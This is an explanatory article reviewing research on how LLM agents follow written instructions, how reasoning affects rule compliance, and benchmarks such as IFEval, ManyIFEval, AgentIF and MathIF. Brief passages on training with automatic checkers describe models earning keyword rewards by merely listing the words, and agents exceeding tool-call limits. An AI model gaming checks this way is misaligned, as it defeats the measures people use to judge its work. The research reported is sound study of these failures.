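# Instruction following and chain-of-thought reasoning in LLM agents: where they succeed and where they break down

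## What an LLM agent is and what following an instruction means

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that works in a loop. It chooses an action, usually a call to a software tool, reads the result, and chooses again until the job is done. Some agents edit code and run tests; others answer customers or manage calendars. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the design as "LLM + Harness". The harness is ordinary code around the model. It assembles the text the model reads, runs the tool calls the model writes, and returns the results. People steer the agent mostly by writing instructions, and the model often writes out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it acts. The instructions and the reasoning may not govern what the agent does, because of how a language model produces text.

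### The loop

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Instructions are part of this text, with no separate channel for commands. When an instruction works, it does so by changing the probabilities of the tokens that come after it.

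Suppose an office manager asks an agent to book a meeting with Ana and Ben on Tuesday afternoon about the March invoices. The company that set up the agent has already told it to put a title on every invitation and make meetings 25 minutes long. A first pass through the loop might go like this.

1. **Context.** The harness joins the company's rules, the descriptions of the calendar tools and the manager's request into one text and hands it to the model.
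2. **Thought.** The model writes that it needs both calendars before it can pick a time.
3. **Action.** The model writes a call to the calendar-reading tool, with the two names and the date.
4. **Observation.** The harness runs the call. Ana is free from 14:00 to 15:00, Ben from 14:30 onwards.
5. **New context.** The harness adds the thought, the call and the result to the earlier text, and runs the model again.

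On the second pass, the model writes that 14:30 suits both people and calls the booking tool for 14:30 to 14:55 with the title "March invoices". On the third pass, it writes a short message to the manager, and the loop ends. The full ordered record of thoughts, actions and observations is called the trajectory.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) defines the context at step t as c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_t), the observations and actions so far. The agent draws its next action from a policy π(a_t | c_t), which gives the probability of each possible action in that context. A thought also counts as an action, but it only lengthens the context and doesn't change the outside world. Writing "14:30 suits both" doesn't book anything, but it makes a booking at 14:30 more likely on the next step. The model carries only the context from one pass to the next, so if the 25-minute rule drops out of the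 context before the booking call, it can no longer affect the booking.

### How text predictors came to take instructions

A model that has only learned to predict text may continue an instruction instead of following it. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reported an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. Given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, OpenAI's GPT-3 might well produce more requests, such as one to explain climate change to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable prediction, because the original request could easily appear in a list of similar ones. Leike explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was guessing as if the request were "text on a random webpage". This is pattern completion, which means producing what the training data or the examples in the context make likely,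 regardless of the instruction.

Three kinds of further training changed the picture, and developers now commonly stack them.

Instruction tuning came first. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took a model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and trained it on 62 existing language datasets rewritten as instructions. They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset, so that a pair of English and French sentences, for example, became a request to translate. They grouped the datasets into twelve types of task and, when testing one type, kept all its datasets out of training. The tuned model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither saw any worked examples. The instructions contributed to FLAN's performance beyond the practice on many tasks, since versions trained without them, or with only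 the dataset's name in their place, did substantially worse on new tasks. Tuning helped little on tasks that required finishing a sentence, which the model had already been trained to do.

The second method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's judgements as the training signal. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) argued that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from doing what a user asks. Their contractors wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT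 to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. InstructGPT still failed to follow some instructions and was poor at noticing false premises in questions.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that this extra training used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training. It suggests that the extra training mostly "unlocks" abilities the web-text predictor already had.

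The third method replaces the human judge with a program wherever a program can do the judging. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, named it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model received a fixed reward if a checking function accepted its output and nothing if it did not, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. About half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems with known answers, and the rest carried written constraints that code can check. *DéjàQ* (2026) describes the same method with each token as an action and the growing text as the state, which makes it a small version of the agent loop.

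The gains on instruction following were small. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 81.1% to 82.4% on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). The training constraints came from IFEval's own catalogue of constraint types, so even that gain is weak evidence that the model got better at following constraints of other types.

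### Reasoning before the answer

Chain-of-thought prompting began with worked examples. Researchers had already tried having models write down intermediate computations, called "scratchpads", as *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) recounts. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write out their steps without any training, by putting eight solved problems in the prompt with the steps of each solution included. One solution says, roughly, that Roger had 5 tennis balls and 2 cans of 3 make 6 more, so he has 11. The model then imitated the format on a new problem. With this method, Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, went from about 18% to about 57% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems.

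Wei and colleagues tested whether chain-of-thought reasoning helps only because extra tokens give the model more computation. They had the model write a row of dots before its answer, as many as the characters in the equation it needed, and the dots did not help. Reasoning written after the answer did not help either, which suggests that the steps do more than call up relevant knowledge. The benefit appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and often scored worse than they did without them.

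A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) got much of the effect with no examples, by starting the model's answer with "Let's think step by step". A second prompt, the harness-like part of the method, fed the reasoning back in and asked for the final answer. The method raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight worked examples still did better, at 93.0% and 48.7%. The phrase brought no reliable gain on commonsense questions.

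In both papers, someone had to prompt the model to reason, but from late 2024 this was no longer necessary. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) introduced o1, a model that had learned through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. Its accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning on each question. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-4o.

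OpenAI did not publish its training method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave a base model a simple template (reasoning first, then the answer) and rewarded it for correct final answers and for following the format. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. During training, the responses grew longer, the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent as the model rechecked its steps, and the AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reasoning also switched between English and Chinese and was hard to read. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

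Models of this type are called reasoning models. Many have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they reason before they answer or act. In an agent, this reasoning replaces the thought in the loop and can run to thousands of tokens before a single tool call.

### Where instructions reach the agent

The early experiments put the instruction only in the user's prompt. A deployed agent reads instructions from several places, written by people who may never have spoken to each other. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a test of coding agents, distinguishes six such places, or instruction surfaces. The right-hand column of the table below applies them to the calendar job.

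| Instruction surface | Who writes it | What it might hold |
|---|---|---|
| Harness default | The platform that runs the agent; users usually cannot edit it | Ask before deleting anything |
| System prompt | The developer who sets the agent's role | Make meetings 25 minutes long |
| Tool description | The author of the tool | Give times on the 24-hour clock |
| Skill description | The author of a reusable procedure | Use this procedure for recurring meetings |
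| Project file | The people who maintain the project | Finance does not meet on Fridays |
| User instruction | The person making the request | Book Ana and Ben on Tuesday afternoon |

All six end up in the same context, along with every tool result. Markers in the text separate the sources, but the model still has to work out from text alone which lines are rules, which rules apply to the current step and who set them. Huang and colleagues point out that most tests of instruction following use only the last row.

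### Following an instruction, or seeming to

The booked meeting has a title, as the company required. But people nearly always title calendar entries, and the booking tool probably has a field for one, so the model would very likely have added a title without the rule. A model's default behaviour is what it does when a given rule is missing from its context. Here the default matches the rule, so the title is equally good evidence that the model followed the rule and that it acted by default. Huang and colleagues note that a coding agent that obeys a rule "may simply have been going to do that anyway", so they also report a separate score, called against-prior accuracy, for rules that oppose the default.

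The 25-minute rule is more informative, since most meetings run for half an hour or an hour, but it is still not conclusive. Some offices routinely shorten half-hour meetings to 25 minutes, and a model may have learned that habit. If the company changes the rule to 35 minutes and the bookings change to match, habit becomes a poor explanation. If the company writes "seven slots of five minutes" and the bookings still come out at 35 minutes, a memorised link between a stock phrase and a stock response also becomes a poor explanation.

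As a working definition, an agent genuinely follows an instruction when its behaviour changes as instructed, even if the instruction goes against the agent's default or comes in an unfamiliar form. This definition concerns only behaviour and leaves open whether the model understands anything.

An LLM predicts the next token whether or not it obeys an instruction, and instruction tuning makes a request followed by compliance a pattern in its training data. It is therefore fair to object that obedience may be just another form of pattern completion. That is right in terms of mechanism, but the two differ in what the output depends on. Under pattern completion, as the term is used here, the output would stay the same if someone rewrote the instruction.

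A single output cannot show that an agent's behaviour depends on an instruction, just as one patient's recovery cannot show that a drug works. The test requires runs with the rule, runs without it, and preferably runs with a different rule. Each condition needs several runs because the choice of tokens is partly random. As a rough model, suppose the instruction determines the behaviour in a fraction f of runs, and in the rest the agent's default behaviour satisfies the rule with probability d. The observed success rate is then f + (1 − f)d. A high d makes it hard to tell whether the agent is following the rule. If d is 90%, an agent that ignores the rule scores 90% and one that follows it half the time scores 95%. If d is 5%, the same two agents score 5% and 52.5%.

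### Three measures

There are several ways to score instruction following, and the same runs can look good or bad depending on which one is used. Suppose the agent does the calendar job four times under its two rules. It puts a title on all four invitations, but books one of them for 30 minutes instead of 25.

Rule-level accuracy is the share of individual rules that the agent followed, here 7 of 8, or 87.5%. Huang and colleagues exclude rules that did not apply, such as one about recurring meetings.

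The strict pass rate is the share of runs in which the agent met every requirement, here 3 of 4, or 75%. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* reported both measures for each model, as instruction-level and prompt-level strict accuracy, and researchers still report both, as in *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (November 2026). IFEval has 834 instructions across 541 prompts, or about 1.5 per prompt, which limits how far the two measures can differ. They can differ much more when there are ten rules. An agent that keeps each of ten rules 95% of the time, with independent failures, keeps them all in only 60% of runs.

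The third measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k repeated trials of the same task. If it succeeded in c of n trials, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n, and one then averages over tasks. For the calendar job, counting a run as a success only if it kept both rules, pass^2 is 3/6, or 50%, and pass^4 is zero. (The similar-looking pass@k asks for at least one success in k attempts, so it goes up with k where pass^k goes down.)

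*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that serve simulated customers under a company's policies, and a task counts as a success if the database ends up in the right state. The paper proposed pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. The average success rate alone doesn't show how consistent an agent is. An agent that always completes the same half of the tasks and an agent that has an even chance on every task both average 50%, but the first has a pass^8 of 50% and the second has a pass^8 of 0.4%.

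## How well models satisfy many written rules at once

The calendar agent had to follow two rules. A deployed agent often has a dozen or more, and breaking one can make the whole task fail. For example, a program that expects pure JSON may fail if the reply opens with "Sure, here it is". The strict pass rate therefore matters most for these agents, and to measure it researchers need a quick way to check whether the model followed each rule.

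### Checking a rule by program

Some rules need no judgement to check. For example, a few lines of code can check whether a reply has fewer than 487 words or contains a comma. IFEval, the 2023 test from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, consists entirely of such rules. Its 25 types of rule cover keywords, length, layout, letter case, punctuation and other features. Most types include a value that can vary, such as the word limit, so one checker works for many prompts.

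*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki et al., 2025) reprints IFEval's checker for the rule "exactly N bullet points". The checker counts the lines that begin with an asterisk or a hyphen and compares the total with N. It gives the same result every time, but it only matches characters, so it counts a line of dialogue that starts with a hyphen as a bullet point and doesn't count an item in a numbered list.

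IFEval also reports a "loose" score, because its strict check can reject a reply that follows the rules. If a prompt asks for an email ending in "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text make a simple text comparison fail. For the loose score, the program runs each check on the original reply and on seven altered copies, for example without asterisks or without the first line, and accepts the reply if any version passes. This can also accept a reply that breaks a rule, since deleting a line can bring an overlong reply under its word limit. The difference between the scores was small. In 2023 GPT-4 kept all its rules on 76.9% of prompts by the strict check and 79.3% by the loose one, and PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, did so on 43.1% and 47.0%.

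Another language model can judge the replies instead, and for rules about tone or content there may be no other cheap option. Harada and colleagues tested this approach on rules that code can check. With five rules per prompt, 57% of replies kept them all according to the code, compared with 82% according to GPT-4o. With ten rules, the shares were 21% and 66%. GPT-4o's leniency hid most of the drop in compliance between five and ten rules, which is what the test is meant to measure.

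IFEval scores are now close to the ceiling. On the leaderboard site LLM Stats, Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, ranked first in June 2026 with 95.0%. LLM Reference, a similar site, lists 89.7% for K-EXAONE, as its developer LG measured it. (On IFBench, a successor with 58 less familiar kinds of rule, the top score is 83.3%, for xAI's Grok 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*.)

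IFEval averages only 1.5 rules per prompt, so a score of 95% on it is weak evidence of how well an agent will follow a dozen rules. Harada and colleagues compared GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, which had all scored between 84% and 86% on IFEval. Given ten rules at once, GPT-4o followed them all 21% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 19%, and Qwen2.5-72B 2%.

### What happens as the rules add up

If a model follows each rule with probability p, and failures are independent, it follows all n rules with probability pⁿ. With twelve rules, a model that follows each one 95% of the time follows all of them in 54% of runs (0.95¹²). This falls to 28% at 90% per rule and rises to 89% at 99%. To follow all twelve rules in 90% of runs, a model would have to follow each one 99.1% of the time.

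Harada and colleagues built a test, ManyIFEval, that shows how far real models depart from this. They took 216 writing tasks from IFEval and made ten versions of each, with one to ten rules attached. The rules came from 15 types, and they combined only those that a single reply could satisfy together. Because the task stays the same while the number of rules grows, harder tasks can't explain a fall in the score. The third column below shows each model's one-rule score raised to the tenth power.

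| Model | One rule | Ten rules, predicted | Ten rules, measured | Rule-level accuracy at ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 100% | 78% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 60% | 48% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 60% | 38% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 54% | 21% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 60% | 2% | 75% |

Every model does worse than predicted, mostly because p, the rate at which it follows each rule, falls as other rules are added to the prompt (last column). GPT-4o followed a single rule 94% of the time, but with ten rules it followed each one only 85% of the time. 0.85¹⁰ is about 20%, close to the 21% measured for following all ten. Harada and colleagues did a more careful calculation, using a separate success rate for each type of rule. When they multiplied rates measured with one rule at a time, their predictions for ten rules were off by an average of 34 percentage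 points across six models. When they used rates measured with all ten rules present, the error fell to 2 points, so the failures are close to independent once the rules are together.

Harada and colleagues leave the cause of the fall open. One of their results suggests that rules can interfere with each other even when it is possible to follow them all. In a second test, on short Python programs with up to six style rules, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines within 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only rule, and 2% of the time when all six applied. Another of the six rules requires a copy of the MIT License, a legal notice several sentences long. Long unbroken lines of license text are a plausible cause of the drop, but this is only my guess.

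 Harada and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The same result shows how an average can mislead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed six style rules 80% of the time on average. If it had followed each rule at that rate, independently of the others, it would have followed all six in 26% of programs. It followed all six in 1%, because it broke one of the rules nearly every time.

Reasoning improved scores. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 38% with ten rules, double the 19% of DeepSeek-V3, which is built on the same base model. o3-mini rose from 53% at low reasoning effort to 78% at high. In one chain of thought, R1 restates the rules and plans how to satisfy them before it writes, collecting words that contain the letter m for a rule that requires six of them.

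### Hundreds of rules

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested models on much longer lists of rules, using a test called IFScale. The model writes a business report, and every rule has the form "Include the exact word X". The researchers took 500 words from American company filings and ran 20 models on lists of 10 to 500 words, in steps of 10, five times at each length. A program searched each report for the words. If a model only listed the words, refused, or wrote something incoherent, the researchers had it try again.

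The table gives rule-level accuracy for five of the models, with the approximate number of required words in brackets.

| Model | 50 rules | 100 rules | 250 rules | 500 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.6% (50) | 98.4% (98) | 84.8% (212) | 68.9% (345) |
| o3, high effort | 99.6% (50) | 98.2% (98) | 97.8% (245) | 62.8% (314) |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.8% (49) | 95.4% (95) | 74.0% (185) | 48.9% (245) |
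| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78.0% (39) | 43.4% (43) | 16.6% (42) | 8.5% (43) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.4% (27) | 27.2% (27) | 9.3% (23) | 6.7% (34) |

Jaroslawicz and colleagues distinguish three patterns of decline as the number of rules grows. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 stay near perfect up to 150 rules or more and then drop ("threshold decay"). GPT-4.1 declines at a fairly steady rate ("linear decay"). Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout fall steeply from the start and then level off at a low score ("exponential decay").

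Claude 3.5 Haiku used about 40 of the required words whether the list had 50 or 500, which suggests that its steep drop in percentage came mainly from the list growing. Some of those 40 words would probably appear in any business report. Report length also limits the strong models. With 500 rules, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a required one, and its reports became noticeably less coherent.

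A rule's position also matters at some list lengths. Dividing the error rate in the last third of the list by the error rate in the first third gives a ratio that is above 1 when later rules fare worse. The ratio starts low, peaks at around 150 to 200 rules, and for most models settles between 1.0 and 1.5 beyond 300. For GPT-4.1 it was 0.65 at 100 rules, 1.67 at 250 and 1.29 at 500, though the 100-rule figure means little because the model missed only about five words per report. Putting the important rules first therefore seems to help most when a model is starting to make more errors, and less when it is missing words throughout the list.

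### Rules from working agents

Including a given word is about the easiest rule to follow. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collects rules that agent developers write in practice. It pairs the system prompts of 50 agents, 40 from GitHub and 10 from industry, with user requests that GPT-4o drafted and people rewrote. The resulting 707 instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 rules each.

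The rules differ in content and presentation. A rule can concern formatting, meaning (such as tone or completeness) or tool use. It can be presented as a plain statement, a condition ("if the output exceeds 100 words, ...") or an example from which the model must infer the rule. Code checks some rules, GPT-4o judges others, and some need both. For example, GPT-4o finds the abstract in a reply and code counts its words.

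The best strict pass rate was 27.2%, from Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B. OpenAI's o1-mini had the best rule-level accuracy, 59.8%. Its results by rule type were typical: 81% on rules shown by example, 66% on formatting rules, 43% on rules about tools and 37.5% on conditional rules. On instructions longer than 6,000 words, every model's strict pass rate was close to zero.

A model can break a conditional rule because it misjudges whether the condition holds, or because it can't do what the rule requires even without the condition. To distinguish these causes, Qi and colleagues took the conditional rules that four models had broken, deleted the "if" part and ran them again. More than 30% of the failures disappeared, which suggests that the models had trouble recognising whether the condition held. The most common errors with tools were using a forbidden tool and omitting a required one,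 and reasoning models were more prone to omit one.

In ManyIFEval, failures on different rules were close to independent when the rules were given together, but in AgentIF they are not. If o1-mini had an independent 59.8% chance of following each of 11.9 rules, it would have passed about 0.2% of the instructions. It passed 26.9%, so its failures must be concentrated in certain instructions. A model that followed every rule in a quarter of the instructions, and 46% of the rules in the rest, would score almost exactly what o1-mini did. The failures are concentrated partly because some instructions have fewer rules than others. A developer can't work out an agent's strict pass rate from its rule-level accuracy, and has to measure it.

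The models tested in AgentIF are now old, but two tests from 2026 cover newer ones. *FIREBENCH* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2026) has 2,470 test items based on what businesses need when software, rather than a person, reads the output. Some items require one of 21 output formats. In others, the model plays a support agent who must collect 10 to 15 details from a customer in a fixed order, one per turn. Other items require the model to return the top rows of a table or decline a question it can't answer. The rest require or forbid particular content. Three of the four researchers work at Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models.

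The best of 11 models, the open DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, scored 74.0% overall, ahead of GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning at 72.7%. Scores varied widely by category: GPT-4.1 came first on formats, with 86.9%, but got only 32.5% of the table rankings right. On rankings, GPT-5.1 scored 93.0% with reasoning and 16.0% in its Instant version. A model that sorts a table wrongly has still tried to follow the instruction, so this category measures sorting skill at least as much as instruction following.

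*CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested rules on a running agent. Each of its 200 cases pairs a question that requires tools with a set of rules, which covers seven of twelve rule types on average. The rules limit the number of tool calls or rounds, fix the order of calls, define which tools and parameters are valid, and set the length, format and content of the final answer. A program checks the rules after every step and, if the agent has broken one, returns an explanation and asks for a correction.

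All nine models solved fewer than 20% of the cases without a violation. GPT-5.2 did best at 18.2%, with reasoning on. If corrected violations are not counted, Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 34.5%, with reasoning off. Both scores also require correct answers to hard questions, so they understate how well the models follow rules. The violation rate measures this more directly. Every model broke at least one rule in more than half the cases, most often a limit on tool calls or a requirement about the content of the answer.

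### Training with automatic checkers

A program that can check whether a reply follows a rule can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, as in *Tulu 3*. The developer adds rules to ordinary requests, has the model write several replies to each, and reinforces the replies that the programs score highest. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) lists RAIF and VerIF among the later methods that use this or related training for precise instruction following.

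When a training prompt contains several rules, the developer has to decide how to combine the checks into one reward. Suppose a model follows each of twelve rules 60% of the time, independently. If only a perfect reply is rewarded, about one reply in 500 receives a reward, and the algorithm has almost nothing to learn from. Rewarding the share of rules followed solves this, but a reply that breaks one of the twelve rules still gets 92% of the full reward, although it may be useless to the person who wrote the rules.

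The checkers' blind spots also affect training. A model can earn the reward for a keyword rule by listing the keywords, and Jaroslawicz and colleagues had to screen out this kind of output. Rules that code can't check need another judge, which introduces the leniency that Harada and colleagues measured. Most tests with programmatic checks also centre on English, as *MM-IFEval-Pro* points out, and a rule such as "capital letters only" has no equivalent in Chinese.

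It is also hard to tell how far such training carries over to other rules. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (2024), which describes an earlier method that used code execution to help train models, found no text shared between its training data and IFEval. This rules out copied prompts, but the two could still share types of rule. The evaluation therefore included FollowBench, which has open-ended instructions that simple code can't check.

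Models do not seem to get better at following rules just because they improve at other skills. Declan Jackson of the testing firm Artificial Analysis says in an article by Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, that instruction following rarely improves as a by-product of training on coding and tool use. Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis's general index in May 2026, yet the leading Claude models scored only 54% to 59% on IFBench. Training for other goals may even make models worse at following rules. Ye and colleagues suspect that agents exceed their limits on tool calls because training rewards them for finishing the task by trial and error, however many calls it takes.

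## When longer reasoning makes models miss instructions

In Harada and colleagues' test of ten simultaneous rules, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 followed all ten twice as often as DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. But two papers from 2025 found that models that reasoned first broke more rules on other tests. Later work suggests that both results can be right, because reasoning helps with some kinds of rules and hurts with others. The effect also depends on whether a prompt or training made the model reason.

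### Prompting a model to reason first

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on IFEval and on ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions whose parts depend on one another. Thirteen of the models answered each prompt twice, first directly and then after being asked to think step by step about the constraints. Twelve of these followed fewer IFEval rules when they reasoned. Llama 3 8B's score dropped the most, from 75.2% to 59.0%, and only Mixtral improved. On ComplexBench, every model did worse with reasoning, though DeepSeek-V3 lost just 0.1 points.

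Li and colleagues then read the cases in which reasoning had changed the result. It often helped with formats and exact wording. One prompt asked for a cover letter that ended with a phone number and nothing after it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answering directly, put a full stop after the number and so broke the rule. When it reasoned, it noted that the number had to be the very last text and left the full stop out. Reasoning hurt when the model planned the content and neglected a mechanical rule such as a word limit, or when it added a helpful extra, such as an English explanation in a reply that had to be entirely in another language. (Some reasoning models also revert to familiar assumptions that the prompt has ruled out, which is a different failure.)

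One published example suggests that the measured losses may be overstated. When asked for an Italian haiku without commas, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a haiku that had none, but Li and colleagues counted a violation because its reasoning contained commas. *ReasonIF* (2025) avoids this confusion by treating rules about the reasoning text separately from rules about the final answer.

To explain the losses, Li and colleagues looked at attention, the set of weights that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. GPT-4o marked the prompt tokens that state the rules; call this set C. If a_j is the attention that the model pays to token j, averaged over the parallel attention units in one layer, then the attention to the rules at that step is

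α = (1/|C|) Σ a_j, summed over the tokens j in C.

The average α over the whole answer was usually lower in the reasoning run than in the direct run. It dropped more when reasoning made the model break a rule than when reasoning helped.

The overall drop in attention is weak evidence that reasoning makes a model neglect the rules. Attention weights sum to one, so a few hundred tokens of reasoning will lower the average weight on earlier tokens even if the rules affect the model's output just as much. The difference between good and bad cases is stronger evidence, since both include reasoning. But it is still a correlation, and the published measurements come from two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

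### Four remedies

Li and colleagues tried four ways to recover the lost accuracy: putting corrected examples of typical failures in the prompt, having the model check and revise its answer in a second pass, letting the model decide whether to reason, and leaving that decision to a classifier trained separately for each model. The table gives the percentage of IFEval rules followed.

| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning | Examples | Self-check | Model decides | Classifier decides |
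|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 44.5 | 84.3 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 13.1 | 34.9 | 45.7 | 47.5 |

Li and colleagues report gains relative to reasoning of up to 16.6 points for the self-check and 11.1 for the classifier. The methods compare less well with direct answering. The classifier beat it for only 3 of the 13 models, and the self-check, which requires a second pass, did so for 7. The classifier's scores come from the half of the prompts held back from its training, so small gaps mean little. On ComplexBench the self-check made most models worse, while both ways of choosing when to reason recovered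 most of the loss. For simple rules like IFEval's, the easiest remedy is often not to ask for reasoning.

### Reasoning length and the distance hypothesis

Turning reasoning off is not much use if the task is a hard mathematics problem. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) introduced MathIF, which tests whether models follow instructions while solving mathematics problems. It has 420 problems, from school exercises to the AIME, each with one to three rules that code can check, such as answering in Chinese or avoiding commas. They tested 23 open models, nearly all of them trained to reason. The best, Qwen3-14B, followed every rule on 50.7% of the problems.

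They also varied how long a model could reason during training. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and trained it further with reinforcement learning on mathematics, under four length limits. Responses over the limit earned no reward, so the model learned to be brief when the limit was low.

| Length limit in training | Average mathematics score | All rules kept on MathIF |
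|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.1% | 17.1% (72 of 420) |
| 1k tokens | 28.7% | 19.0% (80) |
| 2k tokens | 36.3% | 16.4% (69) |
| 4k tokens | 40.0% | 16.9% (71) |
| 8k tokens | 39.8% | 14.3% (60) |

From the shortest limit to the longest, the mathematics score rose by 11 points and the number of problems where every rule was followed fell by 20. The results in between are too close to show a steady decline in rule-following.

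Fu and colleagues suggest that models may apply a rule less reliably after long reasoning because more text separates the rule, at the start of the context, from the answer. In their data, models kept fewer rules when their reasoning was long. But difficulty alone could explain this pattern, since hard problems call for longer reasoning and models also kept fewer rules on them. In a better test, the researchers held the problems fixed and added the word "Wait" whenever the small model tried to stop reasoning, which made it continue. Its rule-level accuracy fell as they raised the number of forced continuations from two to eight.

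If the distance between the rule and the answer is the problem, restating the rule just before the answer should help. Fu and colleagues added "Wait" and then the rule at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B's strict pass rate on the rules rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. A smaller model gained 4.5 points on rules and lost 9.3 on correctness. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B had the worst trade-off, with rule-level accuracy rising by less than a point and correctness dropping from 51.9% to 30.0%.

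The gains fit the distance hypothesis, but repeating the rule might help wherever the repetition appears. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) puts the reminder at the *start* of the reasoning. If the user forbids commas, the software begins the model's reasoning with "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas", and the model continues from there. This raised the strict pass rate on IFEval by 5.7, 5.0 and 6.7 points for three models trained on R1's outputs, and by 3.0 points for QwQ-32B. For the largest R1-trained model, the method beat an ordinary reminder in the prompt by only 1.9 points, so most of its gain probably came from repeating the rule rather than from its position.

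The same paper compared reminders at the start, middle and end of the reasoning, and the early ones worked best. If models missed instructions because of their distance from the answer, the late ones should have worked best. However, the comparison used a test of refusing harmful requests, where a model may need steering before its reasoning settles on an answer. The result might differ for instructions about commas or word limits. The method also requires the ability to edit the model's reasoning, which most providers of closed models don't offer.

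### How far the finding reaches

The large losses in Li and colleagues' data come from prompted reasoning, and the losses from trained reasoning were much smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed 90.6% of IFEval rules with its built-in reasoning off and 90.2% with it on, and its ComplexBench score fell from 69.8% to 69.0%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.9 points below DeepSeek-V3 on IFEval, but the two models also differ in ways other than reasoning.

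Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, made a cleaner comparison by switching the same models' built-in reasoning on and off. Code removed the reasoning before checking the answer, so commas in the reasoning could not count against a model. Turning reasoning on lowered the strict IFEval pass rate of five Qwen3 models (1.7 to 32 billion parameters) by 0.6 to 3.5 points. Of four Hunyuan models from Tencent, three gained 1.5 to 3.3 points and one stayed level.

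These small averages hide a lot of movement. Between 10% and 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail, or the other way, when Senthil Kumar switched reasoning on in a Qwen3 model. Reasoning helped with rules that require the model to count or coordinate across the whole reply, such as a word count or the frequency of a letter. It hurt with rules about exact form, where one stray token is enough to fail: no commas, all lower case, a fixed closing phrase. (The phone number in the cover letter is an exception to that average.)

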